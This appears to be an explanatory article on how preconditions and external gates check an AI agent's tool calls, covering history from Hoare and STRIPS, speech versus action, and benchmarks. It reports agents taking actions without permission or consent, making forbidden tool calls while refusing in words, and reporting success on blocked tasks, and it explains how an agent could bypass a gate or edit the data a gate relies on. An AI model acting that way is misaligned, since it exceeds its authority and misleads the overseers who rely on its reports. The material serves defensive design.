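# Preconditions for AI action: what must hold before an AI system acts, and whether a machine can check it

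## What does it mean for an AI system's action to be admissible?

An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop where it can call software tools, see the results and call more tools. These tools can let it send email, pay invoices, edit files and delete records. An action is admissible when it meets every condition that applies to it at the moment it takes effect. These conditions are called preconditions, or admissibility conditions. Some concern whether the action can work, such as whether the file exists or the account holds enough money. Others concern whether the agent may take it, such as whether the account's owner has agreed or the action stays within the daily limit. A component outside the model, called a gate, can test the conditions and stop an action that fails any of them.

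Programmers and AI researchers worked with preconditions decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. In a conventional program, a payment function runs only where a programmer wrote a call to it, but a language-model agent composes each call from whatever text it has read, some of which may come from strangers.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. The assistant must follow three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. Its transfers to any one payee must not total more than a fixed cap in a day. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further. If a small firm used this assistant to answer mail and pay suppliers, most of the difficulties of checking an action would arise with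 at least one of these rules.

### The agent loop

*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the loop, in which the model never runs anything itself. When the user asks the assistant to settle a supplier's invoice, the firm's application sends the model the request and each tool's description, including its name and the arguments it takes. The model's reply contains a tool call, which consists of the transfer tool's name and structured data giving a payee and an amount. The application reads those values, makes the transfer, and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. The model then produces either a final answer or another tool call, in which case the application repeats the cycle. One reply can contain several calls.

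After the model replies and before the transfer happens, the payment exists only as data in the application's memory. The gate runs at this point. It takes the proposed call and the trace (the sequence of actions and results so far), then allows the call, blocks it, replaces it with another or, in some designs, passes it to a person.

Where a tool runs determines who can check a call before it executes. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that the developer's own application executes, where the developer can add any check. Anthropic's servers run some other tools, including web search, web fetching and a code sandbox, and these have usually finished their work by the time the application receives the reply. A developer who wants a precondition on such a tool has to rely on the provider's controls or leave the tool switched off.

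### Preconditions before AI agents

In 1969, computer scientist Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation for what a program requires and what it guarantees. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, which textbooks now write as {P} Q {R}, to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For the assistant, one such triple would be {the account holds at least €500} transfer €500 {the supplier has €500 more}. The triple doesn't specify what happens when P is false, and it doesn't stop Q from running anyway. It also applies only if Q finishes. Hoare's worked example divides one number by another through repeated subtraction, and he proves the answer correct with no precondition. If the divisor is zero, the loop runs forever and the user gets no answer, but the proof is still valid.

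Planning research turned the precondition into something a machine tests before it picks an action. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that represented the world as a set of logical formulas. Each operator, or type of action, had a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list to add. To push object k from m to n, the robot and the object must both be at m; afterwards the program deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier technical note also titled *STRIPS*, defined an operator as applicable wherever its precondition is a theorem, meaning that the program can prove it from the formulas it holds. A missing fact therefore rules the action out. But the program ran this test while planning, on its own description of the room. If someone had moved the object in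 the meantime, the program could still prove the precondition, but the push would fail.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats a precondition as the caller's obligation in a contract. In its example, a client must give a courier a parcel that weighs at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy or unpaid. In Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, a "require" clause states the caller's obligations and an "ensure" clause states the routine's. A broken precondition is by definition a bug in the caller. Meyer wanted callers to guarantee the precondition and told programmers not to test it again inside the routine. Run-time checks were optional, mainly for debugging, and raised an exception when they failed. AI agents need the check on every call, because nobody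 can prove in advance that a language model will respect a "require" clause.

For Hoare and for the STRIPS planner, a precondition is what an action needs in order to succeed. An agent's preconditions also include permission, which an action can lack even when it would succeed. For example, if the user revoked an assistant's access an hour ago, a payment by the assistant is inadmissible even though the money is in the account, the payee exists, and the bank will accept the transfer.

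Both sorts fit one definition. Let *a* be the proposed action, *s* the state of the world and *h* the trace. A precondition is a predicate *p*(*a*, *s*, *h*), a test that returns true or false, and the policy is the set of predicates that apply to the agent. The action is admissible exactly when every predicate in the policy returns true, so missing consent rules out a payment that requires it, even if the payee is familiar and the invoice is valid. A risk score could allow the same payment, because it adds up evidence and lets strong points make up for weak ones.

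### Steps and outcomes

Admissibility is judged for each step, at the time the AI system takes it. In one run, an assistant pays a supplier €500 after the user approves the payment. In another, it makes the same payment first and gets the approval afterwards. Both runs end with the same bank balance and the same approval on file, so an examiner who looks only at the final state will grade them the same, even though the second payment was inadmissible when the assistant made it. A gate also has to judge steps because it decides before there is an outcome to grade.

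In tests, agents often break rules on the way to a correct result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of these completed runs. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent. In 126 it took an action or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited (one run can fall under several of these). Counting rule violations also changes how models rank. Claude Opus 5 completed the most runs, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of them, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents broke a rule in 11% of completed runs in the easiest settings and 45% in the hardest, so a correct final state is weaker evidence of rule-following on harder tasks.

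Two other papers report the same pattern, though their figures need more careful reading. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state reached through violations, and finds it in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 76% to 78% of a Mistral model's on retail and airline tasks. That count includes faults in how the agent dealt with the user as well as breaches of procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) finds at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, earned a perfect outcome score. However, that model's most frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade but which often made no difference to the result. Violation rates depend heavily on which rules were written down. Missing consent in a medical setting is far more serious than a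 badly timed message, and is the better argument for checking steps.

### What a checker must know

Preconditions differ in what a gate has to know before it can evaluate them, and this decides how hard they are to check.

The form of the call is the easiest to check. To verify that the amount is a positive number or that the recipient field holds an email address, the gate needs only the call and the tool's description.

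Conditions on the state of the world, such as whether a file exists, whether a payee is in the supplier register, or what the balance is, can't be checked from the call alone. Much of what goes wrong in programming work involves such conditions. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 calls that rested on a false assumption. In one, the agent tried to import "env" from a module that offers only "Env". More than 85% of the false assumptions concerned files or the names of Python modules and symbols, and most of the rest concerned the form of the call. However, they found these cases by looking for calls that produced errors, so the count excludes calls that ran without error but lacked permission. Their checker also allows a call when it cannot establish whether a condition holds, which is the opposite of the STRIPS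 rule. That is sensible when a mistaken call adds only a few steps (the median in their data was three), but not when the call is a bank transfer.

Authority is harder to check because the call contains no information about it. A transfer of €500 to a given account looks the same whether the user requested it or the assistant picked up the instruction from a fraudulent email. To tell the two apart, the gate needs information about who made the request, what that person may ask for, and whether the permission is still in force. The consent failures in *BABA-Bench* are failures of authority.

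A gate can check a condition on the run's history only if it has a record of earlier actions. If payments are capped at €1,000 per payee per day, payments of €600 in the morning and €500 in the afternoon to the same payee are each under the cap but together exceed it. A gate that checks each call in isolation will allow both.

The last kind of precondition depends on what the content means, such as whether an email contains personal data or whether a reply commits the firm to a price. A gate cannot look this up in a register, so it has to rely on a judge, a fallible classifier that is usually itself a language model. Two careful people might disagree about the answer.

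The design of a system partly determines which of these kinds a condition belongs to. Checking a daily total requires history if the gate must add up past transfers, but only the current state if the bank keeps a running total. Checking consent requires interpreting meaning if the user writes "fine, go ahead if you think so", but only a simple lookup if the user ticks a box. Anthropic similarly advises developers that if they are writing code to extract a decision from a model's free text, that decision should have been a structured tool call. Moving a condition from prose into a field makes it easier to check, provided that whoever fills in the field does so truthfully.

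### The three rules taken apart

A rule that fits in one sentence may contain several tests of different kinds.

| Rule | Test | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Is the recipient on the approved list? | State of the world |
| | Does the body contain personal data? | Meaning of the content |
| Daily cap per payee | Do today's transfers to this payee, plus this one, stay within the cap? | History of the run |
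| Nothing sent after revocation | Is the user's permission still in force? | Authority, read from the history |

Ray treats the cap and the revocation as exactly checkable. For the cap, the gate keeps a counter for each payee and day and tests whether *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *v* is the new amount and *c* the cap. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could supply its own date could start a new day whenever the counter filled up. The cap also depends on the form of the call, which no rule on the list mentions. If the gate accepted a transfer of minus €500, the counter would fall and make room for more spending. Revocation needs less memory, only a single mark that the gate sets once, but it has to arrive as a recorded event, such as the press of a button. If the user only writes "let's stop using this for a while", someone or something has to decide whether that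 counts as a revocation.

The rule on personal data is the only one that an exact check cannot settle because, as Ray notes, evaluating "contains personal data" requires a fallible judge. An email breaks the rule only if it contains personal data and the recipient is unapproved, so the gate can consult the list first and skip the judge for every approved address. A cautious firm could drop the judge and block all mail to unapproved recipients. This follows Hoare's rule of inference that any condition that logically implies a sufficient precondition is itself sufficient. The stricter rule protects personal data just as well, and a machine can check it exactly, but it stops the assistant from answering a new customer who has only asked about opening hours.

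## How does an AI saying something differ from an AI doing something?

A language model produces text both when it answers a question and when it pays an invoice. The payment is an action because other software uses the text to transfer money. A workable criterion is that an output is an action if it changes something outside the conversation without a further human decision. If an assistant drafts a message to a supplier, the draft is speech when the user reads it and presses "send", but an action when the assistant passes the same words to an email tool that sends them directly.

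Speech and action differ in the last point at which someone can stop an effect. A person decides whether to use a draft, but once an AI makes a tool call, only a gate can stop it from taking effect. The distinction doesn't depend on how much harm an output does, so dangerous medical advice counts as speech and renaming a file counts as an action.

### Hard cases for the criterion

If a chatbot talks an employee into paying a false invoice, its messages count as speech because the employee makes the payment, even though the firm loses as much as if the chatbot had paid it. This makes sense only if the employee really decides, meaning that they can see what will happen and can refuse. A clerk who approves every payment without reading it isn't deciding anything. People also don't decide to be convinced or frightened, and better oversight wouldn't change that. A cruel reply can distress its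 reader at once, and the distress lasts after the chat window closes. To count such replies as speech, the criterion has to stipulate that a listener's beliefs and feelings are part of the conversation, which leaves some serious harms outside any check on actions.

Text can also take effect through a program. Suppose a coding assistant saves a script in a folder, and a server runs every script in that folder at midnight. No human decides anything between the saving and the running, so saving the script is an action with whatever effects the script has. Displaying text can have effects too, because some email and chat programs automatically fetch the images a message refers to when they show it, which contacts an outside server. A gate that checks only the obviously dangerous tools would miss both cases, so a developer has to trace where each output goes.

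Reading data is harder to classify as saying or doing. Looking up a patient's record doesn't change the database, but it copies the record to wherever the model runs, without anyone making a further decision first. Under the criterion, the lookup counts as an action because someone or something new now holds the data. Researchers don't all count lookups this way, which affects how many violations they find.

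An AI's statements can also have legal consequences. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death and asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

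The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably relied on the statement. The chatbot's words led to Moffatt's loss only through his own decision to buy the ticket, so they were still speech under the criterion. If a firm has authorised its assistant to accept orders, however, a reply of "we accept your offer" can conclude a contract without anyone making a further decision, so the reply is an action even though it consists only of words.

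### Speech with conditions of its own

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), called utterances that perform an act performatives. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. Under what Austin called felicity conditions, there must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. When one of these conditions fails, the act misfires and is void. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name has not named the ship. Austin considered insincerity an abuse of the procedure that does not void the act, so a promise the speaker never means to keep is still a promise.

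These conditions look a lot like an agent's preconditions, especially the ones about authority, since only certain people can name the ship or accept the order. But an agent's preconditions need something to enforce them, because an action can take effect even when they aren't met. An unauthorised bank transfer still moves the money, whereas if the wrong person names the ship, the naming has no effect and nobody needs to prevent it. Even a statement can sometimes take effect without authority. The law may hold a firm to an acceptance that its assistant had no authority to give, if the customer had good reason to think it did.

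John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), extended the analysis to ordinary statements and requests. His preparatory conditions are what must already be true for an utterance to succeed fully. Someone giving an order must have authority over the hearer, someone making a request needs a hearer who can do what is asked, and someone asserting something needs evidence for it. Air Canada's chatbot failed the condition on assertions, because what it told Moffatt contradicted the airline's own policy. A machine could have caught at least some errors of this kind by comparing statements about fares with the airline's fare rules. In *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts*, Romanchuk (2026) proposed judging agents' statements by their modality (whether they assert, set a condition, describe or refuse) and their grounding in evidence, without testing whether they are true. The proposal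 was an individual Internet-Draft and has since expired.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check whether the models refuse in text. If a model that refused in text also reliably avoided making the harmful tool calls, a developer could monitor an agent by reading its replies.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this on six models in February 2026. They built simulated workplaces in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each domain, the model had four or five mock tools and received seven harmful requests, most of them worded manipulatively, and two legitimate ones. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, was either neutral, reinforced with safety instructions, or written to encourage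 tool use. They also varied whether the request named the tools, and whether a gate was absent, only recording, or blocking. They ran each combination three times and obtained 17,420 usable data points, 13,533 of them from harmful requests.

The researchers scored the model's text and its tool calls separately. Fixed rules in code determined whether the model had attempted a forbidden call, before any gate could block it. Pattern matching on the final message determined whether the model had refused. A refusal counted as safe only if the message contained none of the personal data the researchers had planted in the tools' results. They called a run with both a safe refusal and a forbidden call a "GAP" case.

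Even with safety instructions in the prompt, every model produced some GAP cases. There were 219 in total, about 5% of the harmful runs under that prompt. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of them and two in the other 52. Nearly half of the 219 cases (108) came from the legal domain.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, safety prompt |
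|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |

The share of refusals that come with a forbidden call is more useful to someone who monitors replies. Under the safety prompt, this share ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%).

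These figures are harder to interpret because the tools ran before the final message. A model may have fetched the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. By definition, no GAP case has planted data in the final message. Cartagena and Teixeira count the fetching itself as the violation, which fits the criterion above. Someone who cares only about what reaches the user could see many of the 219 cases as near misses. A payment can't be seen that way, because refusing afterwards doesn't return the money.

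Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of harmful runs. Among runs with at least one call, 24% of Claude's had no forbidden calls, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so leaving those runs out removes many of the cases that Claude handled well.

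Blocking did not reduce the number of runs with a forbidden attempt. The rates with and without a blocking gate differed by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model, and no difference was statistically significant, though the test would probably have missed effects smaller than 10 to 13 points. Under the neutral prompt, however, the share of runs in which planted data reached the reply was 6 to 31 points lower with the gate. The experiment could hardly have detected deterrence, because a model learned of the gate only when the gate blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira leave the question of what models do after a block to future work, but they mention that some models stopped after a denial while others kept trying, and that some reported success on tasks the gate had blocked.

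The benchmark has other limits. The mock tools returned whatever was requested, without the logins or server-side checks that a real system would add. Pattern matching can misread a refusal, although GPT-5.2, used as a second scorer, agreed with the patterns 97.1% of the time. Most of the disagreements were refusals that the patterns had missed. The rules for forbidden calls also flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. All six models tested now have successors.

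### The same request with and without a tool

In a GAP case, a model's words and tool calls diverge within one run. Another way to study the difference is to give a model the same request twice, once as a chatbot and once with a tool. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank and two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and also forbade evading the cap's intent. They wrote 50 ordinary requests in each of five categories and ran every request on both models in three settings, for a total of 1,500 runs: without tools, with a transfer tool and violations allowed, and with a transfer tool and violations blocked. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 declined in chat and cited the limit, but attempted the full transfer when it had the tool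 and violations were blocked.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1, violations with tool | Mistral 7B, violations with tool | Mistral 7B, violating advice in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% | None reported |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Appeal to authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| High stakes | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, but its results contradict this for Mistral. The jump from zero to 85% is also less informative than it looks, because a chatbot without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The fair comparison is between rule-breaking advice in chat and rule-breaking transfers with the tool. The difference is still large for Llama, which gave no rule-breaking advice in any category. For Mistral, the difference depends on the request,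 and the two rates are identical when the stakes are high.

Yu and colleagues also argue that measuring only completed violations hides risk. On the requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. The gap may be an artefact, because the paper gives both figures for 100 runs but violations could go through in only 50 of them. A model that behaved the same way in both settings would show exactly this halving.

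Giving a model a tool changes several things, and Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, criticise the paired experiment for not separating them. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under a series of conditions. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, with no tools present, barely changed how often the models refused. When tools were visible but the models were told to answer in words, refusals fell by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the models were told to carry out the request, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points compared with plain chat. So the presence of tools reduces refusals by itself, and telling the model to use them usually makes the effect larger. Some of the drop could come from the scoring, however, because a judge model graded the chat replies while software looked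 for particular function calls in the tool conditions.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a measure that doesn't depend on how often a model refuses overall. They took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when tools were available. For five open-weight models, the share was between 10% and 52%. Safety instructions reduced it from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but it was still 39% for Qwen3-14B. The tool versions of the requests were also worded differently, so the unsafe calls can't be attributed to tool access alone. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that also process images, including proprietary ones. It adds that showing the model the original request and image again before its final response partly restores refusals.

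### Newer models

The largest test so far suggests that the problem has become rare in some newer models. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by gender, in five languages and 194,400 trials. Excluding calls that only read from a database and calls without meaningful arguments left 16,822 trials. A judge model found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful call in 8.57% of these, or less than 1% of all trials. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls. Gemini, at least, could use the tools, as it completed all 110 legitimate requests in a separate control. At the other extreme, Llama 4 Scout refused or objected in half of the trials in which it made a substantive call.

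This doesn't show that newer models have closed the gap found by Cartagena and Teixeira. *Lumen-bench* used plain requests or added a single sentence of social pressure, and it didn't count lookups of sensitive records through the database tool, which *Mind the GAP* would count as violations. The 8.57% is also uncertain. When one of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, only two thirds of those the judge had put in this category belonged there, though the judge also missed some. Adjusting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a range from 4.9% to 24.1%. The prompt mattered here too. Harmful calls occurred in 2.76% of trials with ethical instructions and 13.64% of trials without them.

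An operator still needs to watch an agent's calls after the agent has said it will follow the rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), versions of GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the agents gave the same assurance every time, an operator could not have used it to predict which runs would go wrong.

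### Does training on refusals carry over to actions?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing a reply and choosing a tool call are partly separate processes inside a model, and that safety training has mostly affected the first. Work on models' internal activations gives this some support. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the activations whether a request was harmful when tools were present, but the signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. In four of the five models that Gupta and colleagues studied, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. A weakened refusal signal is therefore part of the reason models make unsafe calls, but probably not all of it.

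There is also evidence that the two processes are connected. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven small open-weight models with a single tool for fetching web pages. When the models made a call on a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. The researchers then trained each model on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, with no tool calls in any of them. In three models, harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still made at least 94.9% of the legitimate calls. So training on words alone can change what a model does. It worked less well in the other four, which lost some or all of their legitimate tool use or produced garbled calls. The researchers trained each model only once, and fetching a page is a much milder act than sending money.

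The results also show the reverse problem. Before this training, Mistral 7B answered 59.5% of harmful requests with harmful content from what it already knew, without calling the tool. It called the tool on only 7.8% of them, which could be mistaken for caution. A gate on the tool would have had little to block, and the harmful answers would still have reached the user as text.

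## How does a machine check one action and halt it?

An agent's assurances don't reliably predict its tool calls, so a gate ignores what the agent writes to the user and checks the call itself. For example, if the small firm's assistant proposes to pay €500 to a supplier called Keller Printing, the gate checks that proposed payment.

### The steps of a gate

The gate must first intercept the call, which it can do reliably only if it sits on every path from the model to the bank. A developer can arrange this by giving the bank password to the gate and not to the agent. The bank then refuses any payment request that bypasses the gate, because the request lacks the password.

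Next, the gate puts the call in a standard form. The model might write the amount as "500" or "€500.00", and the payee as "Keller", "Keller Printing Ltd" or an account number. A daily cap that counted payments by name would give the same supplier a new allowance for each spelling. The gate therefore converts the amount to a number and the payee to an entry in the firm's supplier register, and blocks any call it can't convert. It must also send the bank the converted version, because the bank's software might read the original text differently from the gate.

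The gate then fetches the facts the conditions depend on, such as how much Keller has received today and whether the user has revoked the assistant's access. These facts must come from a source the model doesn't control. If the transfer tool had a field named "approved" for the model to fill in, the gate would only check whether the model had written "yes". An invoice that describes its sender as an approved supplier is also unreliable, because the sender wrote it.

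The gate can now evaluate each predicate to determine whether to allow the call. If it substitutes a safer action, such as saving the payment as a draft, that action has to go through the same checks because it can also break rules.

If the decision is to allow the call, the gate executes it. In every case, the gate records the proposal, the facts it used, the result of each predicate and what happened. A person can later reconstruct the decision from this record, and the gate needs it to check conditions that depend on earlier events.

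### The daily cap as a program

A short program can carry out these steps for a cap of €1,000 per payee per day. "Block" here means that the program records the refusal, informs the agent and stops.

```
to transfer(payee, amount):
    id  = look up payee in the supplier register
    day = today's date from the server's clock
    if id is missing, or amount is not above 0: block

    without interruption:
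        spent = total[id, day]
        if spent + amount > 1000: block
        total[id, day] = spent + amount

    answer = ask the bank to pay amount to id
    if answer is "rejected":
        subtract amount from total[id, day]
    record the call, the facts, the decision and the answer
```

In the morning, the assistant proposes paying Keller €600. The total for the day is €0, so this payment would bring it to €600, which is within the cap. The program raises the total to €600 and sends the payment. In the afternoon, the assistant proposes another €500. That would bring the total to €1,100, which is over the cap, so the program blocks the call, the total stays at €600, and the bank never receives a request. A payment of €400 would still go through, because it would bring the total to exactly €1,000.

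The program raises the total before it contacts the bank. If it did so afterwards, the assistant could propose two payments of €600 at the same time, both would pass the check because the total would still be 0, and Keller would receive €1,200. If the bank doesn't answer, the program keeps the amount in the total, since the money may have moved. It may then wrongly block a payment later that day, but it can't let the total paid exceed the cap.

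### Requirements on the gate

The idea of a checker between programs and everything they use comes from early work on computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it, even though any user might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Its implementation had to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

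An AI system can bypass a monitor that doesn't check every action. If the firm's assistant has a gated transfer tool and also a command line on a computer that holds the bank password, it can make a payment through the command line and bypass the gate. Anderson allowed programs to run with the checks suspended only if they counted as part of the security mechanism and met the same requirements.

The gate is tamper-proof only if the agent cannot change its code, its rules, its counters or the facts it relies on. For example, if the supplier register is a spreadsheet that the assistant can edit, the assistant can get any payee approved by adding a row. The gate's checks will then run correctly, but on false data.

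A gate's size matters because testing alone can't establish that it is safe. Anderson pointed out that when testers try to break into a system and fail, its security is still unknown, because the result depends on how good the testers were. People can read a dozen-line program in full, unlike a language-model judge, but they still have to trust the register, clock and banking software the program relies on.

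Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while it handled input and output for a user's program. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. A developer can make a similar mistake with an agent by running the gate in the same process as code the agent writes, since that code might be able to alter the gate.

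A monitor that meets all three requirements still enforces whatever list someone gives it. If the list wrongly includes a fraudulent supplier, the monitor will allow every payment to that supplier.

### When the gate gets no answer

Sometimes the gate can't evaluate a predicate, for example because the supplier register is offline or the bank takes too long to report the balance. A gate that fails closed treats the missing answer as false and blocks the payment. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026), an individual proposal and not an Internet standard, would apply this rule to timeouts, missing evidence and invalid replies. It would also require the decision to come from outside the system that carries out the action.

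Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which people outside can't use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency. The door has to stay shut from the outside, where wrongly letting someone in is the worse mistake, but open from the inside, where trapping someone is worse. For the firm, a wrong payment is usually harder to undo than a late one, so blocking is the better default. However, a fault in the register then also stops payments, and anyone who can knock the register offline can stop the firm from paying its bills.

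Blocking an action is a poor default when stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a car in traffic. In such cases, the developer has to choose a safe substitute in advance, such as slowing down and keeping a greater distance.

### The gap between check and use

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the gate approves a €500 payment to Keller at 10:00 and queues it for the firm's 16:00 payment run. At 14:00, the firm's accountant puts Keller under fraud review because its bank details have changed twice in a week. The queue still sends the money at 16:00. The payment was inadmissible because one of the conditions the gate had checked was no longer true when the payment took effect. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

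The simplest fix is to fetch the facts again and rerun the check at 16:00, immediately before sending. This cuts the gap from six hours to a fraction of a second.

Some facts are hard to recheck, such as whether a manager still agrees to the payment. The firm can make approvals expire after, for example, an hour, so that the assistant has to ask again before the payment run. Expiry only limits how out of date an approval can be. If the manager approves at 10:00 and the fraud review starts at 10:20, the approval is still valid when the payment leaves at 10:30. The approval also has to name the exact payee, account and amount, or the assistant could use it for a different payment.

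An atomic transaction closes the gap where the firm can use one. The database reads the supplier's status and writes the payment in one indivisible step, so the status can change before that step, in which case the gate blocks the payment, or after it, but not during it. The "without interruption" block in the program above does the same for the daily total. This requires the status and the payment to be in the same database, and the bank's ledger is not in the firm's database. The firm can make its own payment order atomic, but the bank acts on that order a little later.

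Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured what can go wrong when a file changes after an agent reads it but before the agent's edit is applied. The experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi fixed the correct result in advance, then shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying the edit. Althoubi could therefore count silent failures, in which an edit lands in the wrong place without causing an error.

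Some agents specify an edit by line number, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". When the lines had shifted by just one, none of these edits worked and 99.1% silently corrupted the file. Edits that quote the text they replace never failed silently when the quotation had to match exactly one place in the file, word for word. The quoted text is in effect a precondition that the editing software tests at the moment it writes. A payment order could include a similar precondition, such as "pay only if Keller's record is unchanged since 10:00".

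Exact matching provides this safety, but it applied only 17.6% of edits once the file had changed. Approximate matching applied 97.7% correctly and put 2.3% in the wrong place, but silent failures rose to 39% for edits with several parts. Althoubi also built a tool that refuses any doubtful match. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only about half of the single-part edits to changed files.

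### Rules that people write in advance

Developers need a way to specify what a gate checks. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user has a son called Bob, but may also have a new colleague with the same name.

```
rule @inspect_transfer
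trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule runs when the agent proposes a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is not a family member, the agent pauses and the user decides whether to continue. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a different action chosen by the developer, or tell the model about the violation and have it plan another step. The software hooks into the loop of LangChain, a common framework for building agents, before each action, when it can still prevent the action, and again after each result and at the end of the task.

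An AgentSpec rule takes effect when all its predicates, which describe unsafe conditions, are true. An action that no rule covers goes ahead, so a developer who forgets to write a rule for a dangerous tool has allowed it. A single rule can instead list what is permitted. For example, one rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, so a laptop doesn't need its own rule.

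Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions and proposed programs for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. They report that AgentSpec stops over 90% of unsafe code, which matches their results (333 of 364) if one excludes two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Acting as the user, the researchers then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. All the instructions were risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

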